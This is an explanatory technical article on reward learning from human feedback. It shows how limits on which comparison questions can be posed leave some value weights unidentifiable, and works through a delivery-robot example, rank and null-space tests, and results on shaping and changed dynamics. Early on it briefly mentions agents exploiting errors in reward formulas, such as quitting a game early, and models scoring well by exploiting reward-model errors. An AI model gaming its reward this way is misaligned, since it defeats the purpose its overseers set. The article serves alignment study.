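# How Feasibility Constraints on Questions Limit What Oversight Can Learn About Values

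## How values are learned from answers to questions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of teaching an AI system what people want by having them judge its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome or step of behaviour is, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In RLHF, people instead answer questions, most often about which of two behaviours is better, and an algorithm works out a reward function from their answers. That reward function depends on which questions people are asked. Some behaviours can't be produced or even described convincingly, and others can't be judged, so questions about them are never asked. If only those questions would reveal a certain value, it stays unknown however many other questions people answer.

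Designers turned to feedback because good reward functions are hard to write. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in busy traffic, where success has no obvious formula. Agents that learn by trial and error tend to exploit mistakes in the formula. Some have quit a game early, for example, because quitting avoided a negative reward. The survey traces the modern method to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring the objective from qualitative judgements such as comparisons.

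### From comparisons to behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages of training for a language model that can already predict text. First, developers train the model to imitate answers that people have written. Then they show people pairs of model-generated answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the choices. Finally, they adjust the model so that its answers score highly under the reward function, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model. They include the penalty because the reward function is only an approximation, and a model optimized hard against it can score well by exploiting its errors. Some newer methods skip the separate reward function and adjust the model directly on the comparisons. These methods rely on the same human choices, so gaps in the questions affect them too.

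The questions are comparisons because comparing replies is easier than writing them. For tone or harmlessness, there is no single correct reply for an annotator to write, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. In Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, each piece of feedback consists of only a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one.

Google (2026) still lists human-preference data among the material it uses to train its Gemini models after initial training on web text and other media. Such data are one of several ways to teach a model values. Anthropic (2026) describes training Claude Sonnet 5.5 towards values set out in a written document, Claude's constitution, with user feedback as a possible part of the data. Limits on questions affect whatever a developer learns by asking them, but a value that the developer knows to write down can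 reach the system another way.

### Weights, features and choices

Working out what an answer reveals takes a model of how people choose. The usual one starts from features of outcomes. A value dimension is one feature that people may care about, and its weight says how much, with a positive sign for good things and a negative sign for bad ones. The utility of an option A is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight:

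u(A) = w₁x₁(A) + w₂x₂(A) + … + wₖxₖ(A)

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this form for a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a cluttered table. The features are the distance from a laptop, the height above the table, the distance from a person and how upright the cup stays. A language model's reward function can have the same form, with unnamed features learned in training. Liu and colleagues give 4,096 of these features for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The form assumes linearity, so it cannot represent, for instance, a person for whom the second damaged parcel is far worse than the first, unless someone adds a feature for that.

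Suppose a delivery robot's routes differ in how much time they save, how many parcels they damage and how much they intrude on people's privacy, measured by the number of homes the robot's camera films in passing. With time measured in units of ten minutes, the owner's true weights on these three features are (3, −2, −1), but the robot's designers do not know them. Each ten minutes saved adds 3 to a trip's value to the owner, each damaged parcel subtracts 2 and each filmed home subtracts 1. A trip that saves ten minutes, damages one parcel and films one home is therefore exactly as good for the owner as no trip.

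When the owner compares two routes, only the differences between them matter. The difference vector lists these differences, with one entry for each value dimension. For example, a route that saves ten minutes and films one home, compared with staying put, has the difference vector (1, 0, 1), and the utility difference is 3×1 − 2×0 − 1×1 = 2. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) observe in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* that two questions with the same difference vector carry the same information about the reward function, even when the routes are quite different.

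People do not pick the better option every time. The standard model of their inconsistency is the Bradley-Terry rule, under which slips are more common when the options are close in utility:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5. A difference of 2 gives 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, so the owner would choose the trip over staying put about 88 times out of 100. To fit a reward function, the designers apply the rule in reverse. If the owner chooses the trip 88 percent of the time, they take the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.88/0.12), and get a utility difference of about 2. This gives them one equation for the unknown weights, time plus privacy equals 2.

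The slips are useful because their frequency shows how much the owner prefers the trip to staying put. If the owner never slipped, the choices would show only that the trip is better, and nobody could tell weights of (3, −2, −1) from weights of (30, −20, −10). Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) caution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people's errors follow a different rule from the one assumed, the fitted sizes can be wrong even where the fitted order is right.

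### Too few answers, or the wrong questions

Suppose the designers ask only that question, repeatedly. With n answers, the standard error of the estimated utility difference is 1/√(n × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 0.31 for 100 answers and 0.03 for 10,000. A hundred times as many answers therefore give ten times the precision, but no number of answers will show how the total of 2 divides between time and privacy. This is because an owner with weights (1, −2, 1), who somewhat likes the robot to film homes, would give each answer equally often.

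Asking about other routes may or may not help. Suppose every shortcut in the owner's district passes one home for each ten minutes it saves. The table gives the probability that each owner prefers the first option.

| Comparison | Difference vector | Weights (3, −2, −1) | Weights (1, −2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut or staying put | (1, 0, 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Short cut with one damaged parcel or staying put | (1, 1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
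| Careless or careful driving on the same road | (0, 1, 0) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Short cut past no homes or staying put | (1, 0, 0) | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Only the last comparison distinguishes the two owners, and the district has no such street. The question set is all the questions that designers can in practice ask the people giving feedback. Weights are identifiable if unlimited answers to every question in the set would determine them uniquely, apart from harmless changes of unit. If the question set consists of the first three comparisons, the weight on damage is identifiable, but the separate weights on time and privacy are not.

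Learning from choices has a general limit. Skalse and colleagues write that no amount of preference data can distinguish two reward functions that induce the same preferences over behaviours. Liu and colleagues add that when the reward is linear in its weights, comparisons can identify only the directions of the weights that change some difference in reward. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) credits the underlying observation to work from 2000 on inferring rewards from demonstrations.

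Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is not a problem when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome. This condition holds inside the district, because both sets of weights rank all the available routes alike. It no longer holds when the robot moves to a town with two equally short routes, one past no homes and one past two. The true weights give these routes utilities of 3 and 1, while the other weights give them 1 and 3, so a robot optimized for the other weights would take the route past the homes on every trip.

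### Four limits on questions

Gaps like the one in the district come from limits on what designers can ask. A scenario has to be realizable, evaluable, ethically permitted and affordable, and designers can't use a question if either of its options fails even one of these requirements.

A scenario is realizable if someone can produce it in the world, in a simulator or in a credible description. The short cut that passes no homes can't be produced in the world, since the street does not exist. The designers could still build the street in a simulator or ask the owner to imagine it, and this would make the question usable if the owner found the imagined street believable enough to answer as if it were real. Simulators make more scenarios available, but still a limited number. Merker and colleagues generated 50,000 movements of a robot arm by bending random paths, and drew every question from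 the 60 percent they had set aside for training.

To be useful, a scenario that can be shown must also be evaluable, meaning that a person can observe and understand it well enough to judge it by their own values. Suppose the owner watches a video of the short cut and never notices that the camera points at a bedroom. The owner then answers as if the difference vector were (1, 0, 0) and picks the trip 95 percent of the time instead of 88. Designers who already knew the weight on time would conclude that the owner places no weight on privacy. Merker and colleagues allow for such lapses by multiplying each feature by a number for how much attention it gets, so a feature that gets no attention has no effect on the choice. Designers learn nothing about a person's values from a question whose options differ only in features the person doesn't notice.

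Often nobody knows what people noticed when they chose. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice frequencies alone cannot separate the reward, the attention people paid, and their defaults, which are leanings towards one option unrelated to its reward. Any candidate reward function fits the data perfectly under some pattern of defaults. Neither more answers of the same sort nor a larger reward model resolves this, so a failure of evaluability can leave designers incurably ignorant about the reward even when they can stage any scenario. The proof lets defaults vary freely from pair to pair, which is a permissive assumption. Outside evidence about what people looked at, or a good reason to think that defaults are small, would narrow the ambiguity.

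Some questions are easy to ask but unethical. One more comparison would distinguish the two owners in the district. In it, the robot either stays put or drives past a home and films it without saving any time. The difference vector for the drive relative to staying put is (0, 0, 1). The true owner would prefer the drive 27 percent of the time and the other owner 73 percent. Any robot with a camera could do this, but it would be filming the neighbours only to ask the question. The limit is more serious when the stakes are higher. Kaufmann and colleagues give two examples of harm that wrong reward functions could cause: a care robot injuring someone and a self-driving car endangering other people on the road. Designers would very much like to know how people weigh such outcomes, but they cannot ethically stage an injury to find out.

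The last limit is the time and effort that answers take. Drago and colleagues measure this by the number of times a human annotator has to answer, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* suggests selecting the most informative pairs so that the work stays feasible for human experts. Usually the limit means too few answers, since an owner who is willing to answer 100 questions won't answer 10,000. But if a single answer takes more time or effort than is available in total, the question can't be answered at all. For example, comparing two delivery policies by how customers feel about them after a year requires running both for a year.

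### An acknowledged gap in the theory

Much of the mathematical work on reward learning sets these limits aside, sometimes openly. Drago and colleagues list as a limitation that their methods assume a learner can construct trajectories at will. A trajectory is a record of the states a system passes through and the actions it takes. They leave to future work the case in which a learner can explore an environment only by acting in it. Their stated concern is the difficulty of generating trajectories, and the extreme case is a trajectory that no course of action can produce. Skalse and colleagues also leave open what happens when the compared trajectories are restricted, for example to a minimum and maximum length. Both passages concern which behaviours are available for comparison, not whether a person could judge them.

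Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, state this assumption explicitly and defend it. They study how to choose AI outputs for a large population when each member answers only one or two comparisons. They assume that for any direction a difference vector could take, someone can generate a prompt and two responses that differ in that direction. They argue that their impossibility results still hold when the set of questions is restricted, because removing questions cannot let anyone learn more. Their positive results give an upper limit on what can be learned, and reaching it becomes an "engineering challenge of generation".

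The first part is sound. The second is more reassuring in some cases than in others. Text is easy to vary, so the assumption may be close to true for a language model, although a reader still has to be able to judge the two responses once they are generated. In the robot's district, the difference vector is missing because there is no street that would produce it, and a better method of generating routes would not change that.

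## Testing which value dimensions a question set can reveal

Designers can find a gap like the district's missing street before they ask anyone a question. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, unlimited answers to a question reveal the utility difference between its two options and nothing else. What a whole question set can reveal therefore depends only on its difference vectors, and a short piece of linear algebra is enough to check it:

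1. List the features that people may care about. For the delivery robot these are time saved, damaged parcels and filmed homes.
2. Write every question that designers can ask as a difference vector. In the district these are (1, 0, 1) for the short cut, (0, 1, 0) for careless driving and (1, 1, 1) for the short cut with a damaged parcel.
3. Stack the vectors into a matrix, with one row for each question and one column for each feature.
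4. Find the rank, which is the number of rows left after deleting, one at a time, any row that is a weighted sum of the remaining ones. Here (1, 1, 1) is the sum of the other two rows, so the rank is 2. The weights are all identifiable only if the rank equals the number of features, which is 3.
5. If the rank is too low, find the null space. It contains the vectors whose product with every row is zero, where the product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A vector (a, b, c) has a zero product with (1, 0, 1) if a + c = 0, and with (0, 1, 0) if b = 0. That leaves (1, 0, −1) and its multiples.

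Every nonzero vector in the null space is an unlearnable direction, because adding it to the weights changes no answer. For example, adding −2 times (1, 0, −1) to the owner's true weights (3, −2, −1) gives (1, −2, 1), the weights that fit every answer in the district but lead to the wrong route in the town.

In *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, Li and Xu (2026) prove that a rank condition of this kind is both necessary and sufficient for identifying the weights from Bradley-Terry choices when the amount of noise is fixed. One of their examples has two features and four options, (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). People compare (0, 0) with (1, 1), and (0, 1) with (1, 0), but never an option from one pair with an option from the other. Up to sign, the difference vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the rank is 2 and both weights are identifiable. If each option had a separate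 score instead, these answers could not rank an option from one pair against an option from the other. Shared features make that ranking possible, so it depends heavily on having the right list of features.

The test assumes unlimited answers, so a question set that passes it can still fail in a small sample. Li and Xu point out that the usual estimate does not exist when the answers fall too neatly on one side. If the owner answers the short-cut question ten times, there is about a 28 percent chance that all ten answers favour the short cut, which would make the best-fitting utility difference infinite. Collecting more answers fixes this problem.

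### Combinations of weights

A question set with too low a rank still reveals some combinations of weights. A combination is estimable if unlimited answers would determine its value. This happens exactly when its coefficients lie in the span of the rows, meaning that they are a weighted sum of rows. Time plus privacy is estimable because its coefficients, (1, 0, 1), are a row, and its value is 2. The coefficients (2, −3, 2) are also in the span, since they equal twice (1, 0, 1) minus three times (0, 1, 0), so designers can work out that this combination equals 10. Privacy alone, with coefficients (0, 0, 1), is not estimable because the product of its coefficients with the unlearnable direction (1, 0, −1) is −1, and any nonzero product rules out estimability.

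Designers can apply the same check to the robot's later decisions. If the difference vector between two new routes lies in the span, the existing answers determine which route the owner prefers. If it doesn't, the robot needs a rule for acting on several sets of weights at once, which a later section covers.

Statisticians who plan experiments use the same condition. Papp (2010), in *Optimal Designs for Rational Function Regression*, writes it as range(K) ⊆ range(M). The columns of K hold the coefficients of the combinations that the experimenter wants to know, M is the information matrix, and the range of a matrix is the span of its columns. To build M, multiply each question's vector by itself to form a table of products, weight the table by the question's share of the budget and by how precise its answers are, and add up the tables. If the designers split their budget evenly between (1,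 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and both are equally precise, the result is half of this table:

| | Time | Damage | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Damage | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The columns span the same space as the two questions. Papp considers measurements with normally distributed errors, but the condition also applies to choices. For choices, the precision weight is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. This weight is above zero for anyone who sometimes makes mistakes.

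The range check is necessary because standard formulas give plausible numbers even for combinations that fail it. The formula for the variance of an estimated combination is KᵀM†K divided by the number of measurements, where M† is the pseudoinverse, which exists even when M's rank is too low for it to have an inverse. For the table above and measurements with unit noise, KᵀM†K is 2 for time plus privacy and ½ for privacy alone. A program that skipped the range check would therefore report the weight on privacy as the more precise estimate, even though the answers cannot separate it from the weight on time.

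Li and Xu describe how to get a unique estimate when the rank is too low, by requiring that the weights have no component along any unlearnable direction. For the owner, this turns (3, −2, −1) into (1, −2, 1), because the requirement splits the total of 2 evenly between time and privacy. The new weights are unique and fit every answer, but they describe someone who likes the robot to film homes. Designers can get this result without choosing to, because fitting programs often add a small penalty on large weights. With plentiful answers, the penalty favours the shortest vector that fits, which is also (1, −2, 1).

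### Constant, entangled and missing features

If a feature never varies within any question, its column contains only zeros and its weight is completely unknown. Suppose the robot's noise bothers people only at night, but the questions can only include daytime routes. None of the options then involves noise at night, so the answers don't depend on how much people mind it.

A version of this is built into training data for language models, because people usually compare two replies to the same prompt, and whatever the replies share cancels out. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, note that adding the same amount to the scores of all replies to a prompt changes no comparison. This is harmless when the model only has to choose among replies to that prompt, but it can cause problems when comparing different kinds of text. *ResponseRank* (2025) cautions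 that a reward model can meaningfully compare only items or features connected by similar comparisons in its training data. If people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, their answers don't show whether a user would rather have a poem or a recipe.

A column can also be zero because people don't notice that feature, so it doesn't affect their answers. Merker and colleagues use this deliberately. Their robot tells its user which features to focus on, and the model of the user's answer leaves out the rest. The matrix should therefore contain the differences that people take into account, and designers have to check separately which ones those are.

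When features vary but always move together, each has a nonzero column, but the columns are linearly dependent. Time and filmed homes in the district are the simplest case, since their columns are identical. With more than two features, checking pairs of columns can miss a dependence. Suppose the robot's battery use rises by one unit for each ten minutes of driving and one unit for each parcel carried. With driving time, parcels carried and battery use as the features, the askable vectors might be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). No two columns are proportional, but the third is the sum of the other two, so (1, 1, −1) is an unlearnable direction. This ambiguity never affects a decision if the formula for battery use holds for every route the robot could take, but it will matter in a hilly town if the formula holds only because the district is flat.

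One unusual question can be enough to separate entangled features. A street that saves twenty minutes and passes one home would give the row (2, 0, 1). The product of this row with (1, 0, −1) is 1, not 0, so the rank would rise to 3. If the district had contained a few such streets among thousands of ordinary ones, the question set would have passed the test. Most questions would still have revealed little about how weight is split between time and privacy, so precision would depend on which ones the designers picked, which the section on choosing questions covers.

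The test cannot detect a feature that nobody listed. Suppose the designers never think of privacy and list only time and damage. The askable vectors become (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which have rank 2. There are two features, so the question set now passes, although it reveals no more about the owner's values than it did when it failed. The fitted weight on time is 2, the sum of the owner's weights on saved time, 3, and on the filming that always accompanies it, −1. All predictions within the district are correct, but in the town the robot rates two equally short routes the same, even though one passes no homes and the other passes two.

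Answers sometimes reveal that a feature is missing from the list. If two questions have the same difference vector but people answer them with clearly different frequencies, then either people are noticing something that is not on the list or the assumed choice rule is wrong. Designers can detect this only if they repeat questions, since Li and Xu note that without repetition the observed frequencies are not reliable estimates of the choice probabilities. Even repetition would not help in the district, because the missing feature there varies with a listed one, so the model would still fit the answers.

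Several methods for finding neglected values also begin from a list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a search for features that a person's demonstrations leave underspecified. Features that the person consistently optimized vary little across the demonstrations, while wide variation can mean that the person either didn't care about a feature or didn't think about it. The method uses a language model's common sense to decide which listed features are likely to matter. Merker and colleagues mention that features could also be extracted from a language model, but their own method takes the candidate features as given. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead learns both the features and their weights. Designers who learn features this way should repeat the rank test whenever the list changes, since each new feature adds a column.

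### When every step has its own reward

Drago and colleagues study a case that is in one respect the hardest, because different situations share no reward parameters. Their environment has S states and A possible actions, and an episode lasts H steps. The reward function assigns a separate number between zero and a maximum Rmax to each action in each state at each step, which makes HSA unknowns. The vector for a question has one entry for each unknown. The entry is 1 if only the first trajectory contains that state and action at that step, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. They call the matrix formed by stacking these vectors the query matrix. It is the matrix of the rank test with a very long list of features.

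A set of questions is called sufficient if its answers rule out the same reward functions as answers to all possible questions would. A basis is a sufficient set with the fewest questions. The smallest example has two states, two actions and one step, so there are four trajectories. Comparing trajectory 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4 gives the rows (1, −1, 0, 0), (0, 1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). If people's choice probabilities are known, these three questions form a basis. The matrix of these rows has rank 3 although there are four unknowns, but the one direction the questions can't reveal, (1, 1, 1, 1), is harmless because it raises every reward by the same amount. When auditors find that the rank is lower than the number of unknowns, they should therefore check the null space before concluding that something important is missing.

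How many questions a sufficient set needs depends on what an answer reveals. Drago and colleagues prove these lower bounds for the worst case:

| What an answer reveals | When questions are chosen | Questions needed | 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only which option is better, without slips | All in advance | HSA(SA − 1)/2 | 3,900 |
| Only which option is better, without slips | One at a time | On the order of HSA log₂(SA) | About 1,100, times a constant |
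| The exact choice probability | All in advance | H(SA − 1) | 195 |

If the person answering never slips, each answer shows only which of two state-action pairs ranks higher. Two pairs that are neighbours in the true order can be told apart only by comparing them directly. Nobody knows in advance which pairs will be neighbours, so a fixed list of questions has to include every comparison. A designer who sees each answer before choosing the next question can skip some comparisons, because if a beats b and b beats c, then a must beat c. The task is then the same as sorting a list. An exact probability also gives the size of the difference. These sizes can be added along a chain of comparisons, so SA − 1 comparisons per step are enough. Drago and colleagues say that expecting a probability as feedback is unrealistic. In practice, designers would estimate it by asking each of the 195 questions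 many times.

Their Theorem 4.3 assumes error-free answers and applies to any minimal sufficient set of questions, meaning a set that stops being sufficient if any question is removed. It states that removing one question from such a set leads, in some environment, to an error of Rmax, the largest possible. In the proof, the removed question compares two trajectories that are neighbours in the true order, and the other answers are consistent with either trajectory being better. One reward function that fits those answers gives almost nothing to the first trajectory and almost Rmax to the second, and another does the reverse. As these values approach zero and Rmax, the distance between the two functions approaches Rmax.

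Several assumptions contribute to this result, so a limited question set may be less of a problem than it suggests. The theorem assumes answers without slips, which don't show how strong a preference is, so the gap between neighbours could be enormous. It also assumes the worst environment and reward function. And it measures error by the largest gap in any single reward between the functions that fit the answers and the correct ones, even if that reward never affects what the system does. An owner who is almost indifferent between two trajectories loses little if the robot picks the wrong one, but the theorem allows for the possibility that the stakes were as high as they could be.

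Shared features reduce the number of questions needed more than they reduce the damage from losing one. In the district, any two of the three questions have rank 2, so designers can drop one without losing a learnable direction. Dropping a second creates a new unlearnable direction. Even with exact probabilities, the answers do not limit how far the true weights may lie along it, so any limit has to come from outside knowledge about how large the weights can be.

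### Learning the ranking without the reward

Drago and colleagues aim for a reward function that is accurate everywhere because it transfers better to new agents and altered environments. They acknowledge that finding a good policy, a rule for choosing actions, takes fewer questions and requires the reward function to be accurate only in situations the policy encounters. Saravanan (2026) goes further in *The Feedback-Operator Theorem* and asks whether the ranking of policies is identifiable, rather than the reward function.

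In this set-up, each policy has a vector of consequences, and a feedback operator turns the difference between two policies' consequences into signals. The signals need not be human judgements. ICML's 2026 workshop *RLxF* lists resource consumption, safety metrics and market responses among its examples of what its organizers call world feedback. Saravanan proves that the ranking is exactly identifiable if and only if the signals determine which policy is better for every attainable difference, meaning every difference that some pair of policies could produce. Two attainable differences that produce the same signals must therefore give the same verdict on which policy is better.

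Whether measurements can identify the owner's ranking of policies depends largely on which differences between policies are attainable. Suppose the robot's instruments record time saved and parcels damaged, but nobody counts filmed homes. In the district, if one policy saves *a* more units of time than another and damages *b* more parcels, it also films *a* more homes. The owner's utility difference is therefore 3*a* − 2*b* − *a*, or 2*a* − 2*b*, so the two readings determine the ranking. In the town, switching from the route past no homes to the equally short one past two leaves the owner worse off by 2 but changes neither reading, so the same instruments cannot identify the same owner's ranking there.

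Saravanan also gives a version that is easier to check. Suppose a finite list of linear inequalities decides whether a change is an improvement. The improvements then form a cone with flat sides, or facets, and each facet has its own vector of weights. If the attainable differences extend in all directions, the ranking is identifiable exactly when the signals reveal the weighted sum for every facet that separates better from worse. This is the estimability condition applied to each facet. If the noise is normally distributed, each facet also has a noise level, given by a formula of the same form as KᵀM†K, and the noisiest observable facet governs how hard the ranking is to learn.

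A ranking of policies can be identifiable even when no single reward function of the usual step-by-step kind represents it. For example, an owner might refuse to trade privacy against time and count one policy as better than another only if it is at least as good on both. Some pairs of policies would then have no ranking, whereas a single reward function gives each policy a number and so ranks every pair. A learning method that fits one reward function would therefore impose a trade-off that this owner rejects.

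Saravanan's criterion is easier for an auditor to meet than full identification of the weights, and it is often closer to what matters. It is also more fragile, because the guarantee covers only the differences attainable when someone draws up the list. A single new street can add a difference that the signals do not settle.

### Values that are not a weighted sum

The rank test assumes that utility is a weighted sum of the listed features. Some departures from this assumption are easy to handle. Li and Xu show how to approximate a curved value by cutting a feature's range into segments and giving each segment its own weight. For an owner who minds the second damaged parcel far more than the first, designers would split the damage column into one column for each parcel. This makes the test stricter. If every question in the district involves at most one damaged parcel, the second parcel's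 column is all zeros and its weight can't be identified. The original test counted damage as identifiable because it assumed that the second parcel matters as much as the first.

Interactions need extra columns too. Suppose saved time is worth less to the owner when a parcel breaks on the way. Designers can add a feature equal to time multiplied by damage, worked out for each option before taking the difference. With the features in the order time, damage, privacy and time × damage, the three district questions become:

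| Comparison | Difference vector |
|---|---|
| Short cut or staying put | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Careless or careful driving on the ordinary road | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Short cut with one damaged parcel or staying put | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

Subtracting the rows for the plain short cut and for careless driving from the row for the short cut with damage leaves (0, 0, 0, 1), so the weight on the interaction is estimable. The question about the short cut with damage, which was redundant when the designers assumed a simple weighted sum, is now the one that can show that assumption is wrong. A weighted sum predicts that the owner will choose that trip 50 percent of the time. If the owner chooses it only 12 percent of the time, the utility difference is about −2 instead of 0, so the weight on the interaction is also about −2. In the district, however, nobody could tell whether damage interacts with time or with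 filmed homes, because those two products are always equal.

Designers who keep only as many questions as the rank requires lose this kind of check. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that relatively few comparisons would in principle be enough if rewards were linear in the features, but that datasets should be considerably larger because in practice it is generally unknown whether they are. Adding every possible interaction is impractical. Twenty features have 190 pairwise products, and each product needs questions in which it varies separately from everything else.

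The most general case is a utility that depends on a whole trajectory and does not break down into rewards for single steps. Drago and colleagues point out that every trajectory must then appear in at least one question. There are (SA)^H trajectories, or about 102 million for 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, compared with 195 questions for step-by-step rewards and known probabilities. They suggest fitting step-by-step rewards as an approximation, which performs slightly worse, and refer to a result in their earlier paper, *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025).

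For language models, which are nonlinear in most of their parameters, Han and colleagues replace the difference vector with a sensitivity vector, which records how much a small change in each parameter would alter the predicted utility difference. In a linear model this is the difference vector multiplied by a constant, but in a nonlinear model it changes with the parameters. Han and colleagues define the learnable directions at the true parameter values, which nobody knows, so an auditor can compute them only at the fitted values. The result therefore holds for small changes around the fitted model and may be wrong further away. Their analysis also assumes that all candidate parameters differ from the true ones only in learnable directions. This assumption excludes harmless shifts that affect every reply to a prompt equally, but it also excludes any value on which the available pairs of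 replies never differ.

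## Learning from behaviour that the environment allows

The rank test starts from a list of difference vectors, and in multi-step tasks the environment largely determines which vectors are on that list. Designers can only film a robot doing what roads, gates and gravity allow. If the environment later changes, the robot may be able to do things that nobody could judge before, and its behaviour then depends on parts of the reward function that the earlier answers gave no information about.

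The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, such as the places where a robot can be, and a set of actions. After each action the environment moves the system to a next state, with probabilities, called the dynamics, that depend only on the current state and the action. Each transition, meaning a state, the action taken in it and the state that follows, has a reward. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps from the start multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

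A transition is possible if the dynamics give it a probability above zero. It is reachable if it also lies on some possible trajectory that begins in a starting state. Suppose the delivery robot starts at its depot and can drive to a corner, then on to the customer. A nearby courtyard is behind a locked gate. If someone lifted the robot into the courtyard, it could drive out to the customer, so that transition is possible. But no trajectory from the depot includes it, so it is unreachable. Driving from the depot straight across the canal to the customer is impossible because there is no bridge.

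### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues work out which parts of a reward function remain undetermined when people answer every available comparison an unlimited number of times and make errors at the rates the Bradley-Terry model predicts. In Theorem 3.8, they consider fragments, which are stretches of behaviour of any length that can start in any state, and prove that comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible transition.

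The proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens and the return is zero. The choice frequency then gives the transition's reward in the usual way, so if the owner prefers the drive out of the courtyard to the empty fragment 88 percent of the time, that drive has a reward of about 2. No comparison involves driving across the canal, so its reward could be 100 or −100. Skalse and colleagues use the term "mask" for a change of this kind, which alters rewards only within a chosen set of transitions.

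The theorem depends on very flexible questions. People have to judge one step by itself, including steps from places the robot never gets to. In practice they more often compare whole trajectories that begin in a starting state, and Theorem 3.9 shows that these comparisons leave more open. They don't constrain the rewards of any unreachable transitions, which now include the drive out of the courtyard. They also can't detect potential shaping. To shape a reward function, choose a number Φ(s) for each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition from s to s′. The number must be zero wherever the task ends and the same for all starting states. In this example γ is 0.9, Φ is 10 at the corner, and Φ is 0 elsewhere:

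| | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to corner | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 10 |
| Corner to customer | 2 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −8 |
| Return of the whole trip | 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 | 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8 |

Entering the corner earns a bonus that leaving it takes away, so no comparison of complete trips can distinguish the two reward functions. A question about the second stretch alone would distinguish them. The owner would prefer that stretch to nothing 88 percent of the time under the original rewards, but less than once in a thousand times under the new ones.

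### When the environment stays the same

Neither gap affects what the robot should do if the environment never changes. The robot never makes an unreachable transition, so a wrong reward there has no effect. Shaping lowers the return of every trajectory by Φ at its starting state, so trajectories that start in the same state keep their order. Skalse and colleagues find that in a fixed environment most of the data sources they study contain enough information to compute an optimal policy.

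They list one exception: comparisons without slips in environments where chance plays a part. Suppose an owner always prefers a parcel at the door to a parcel at the kerb, and a parcel at the kerb to one in the canal. The robot can't work out from this order whether to settle for the kerb or try for the door when trying carries a one in ten chance of ending up in the canal. It also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, and sometimes it can learn this from trajectories of different lengths. With γ at 0.9, one step worth 1.9 is as good as two steps worth 1 each, so if the owner is indifferent between them, the robot can infer that the single step is worth 1.9 times as much as each of the other two. In other environments, nothing provides this information.

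Potential shaping stays harmless when the dynamics change, provided the discount factor stays the same and the reward function depends on the next state. The bonus for entering a state and the deduction for leaving it then cancel along any path, old or new. Masks are more dangerous because changes to the environment can make previously impossible moves possible. If the city builds a bridge over the canal or someone unlocks the courtyard gate, the robot will act on whatever reward the learning algorithm happened to assign to the new moves. Skalse and colleagues note that when two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the new one depends mostly on the algorithm's built-in tendencies, which a later section examines.

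### Demonstrations when the dynamics change

People also reveal their values by acting. The owner might steer the robot by remote control, and each move would show which of the available actions the owner thought best. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such demonstrations. The environment limits demonstrations even more than it limits comparisons, because a demonstrator chooses only among actions, and the environment's dynamics determine their outcomes.

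Suppose a ramp leads to the customer's door, and a robot that takes it arrives 90 percent of the time and slides into the canal 10 percent of the time. Whether the owner takes the ramp depends only on the average reward over these outcomes. Two very different reward functions can have the same average:

| | Owner's rewards | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving at the door | 10 | 0 |
| Sliding into the canal | −50 | 40 |
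| Average on the dry ramp (90% door, 10% canal) | 4 | 4 |
| Average on the icy ramp (50% door, 50% canal) | −20 | 20 |

Demonstrations on the dry ramp fit both columns, but a robot that has learned the other rewards will readily take the ramp when it ices over. Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that this can happen wherever the dynamics change. Whatever average rewards we choose in the new environment for the states and actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function produces those averages and still fits all the old data. For each such state and action, the reward function must satisfy two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

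The theorem covers demonstrations and any other data computable from the expected returns of actions, but not comparisons of fragments. An owner who compares a slide into the canal with nothing happening reveals the −50 directly, since the slide is a possible transition even on the dry ramp. This is a good reason to ask people about rare outcomes as well as watch them act.

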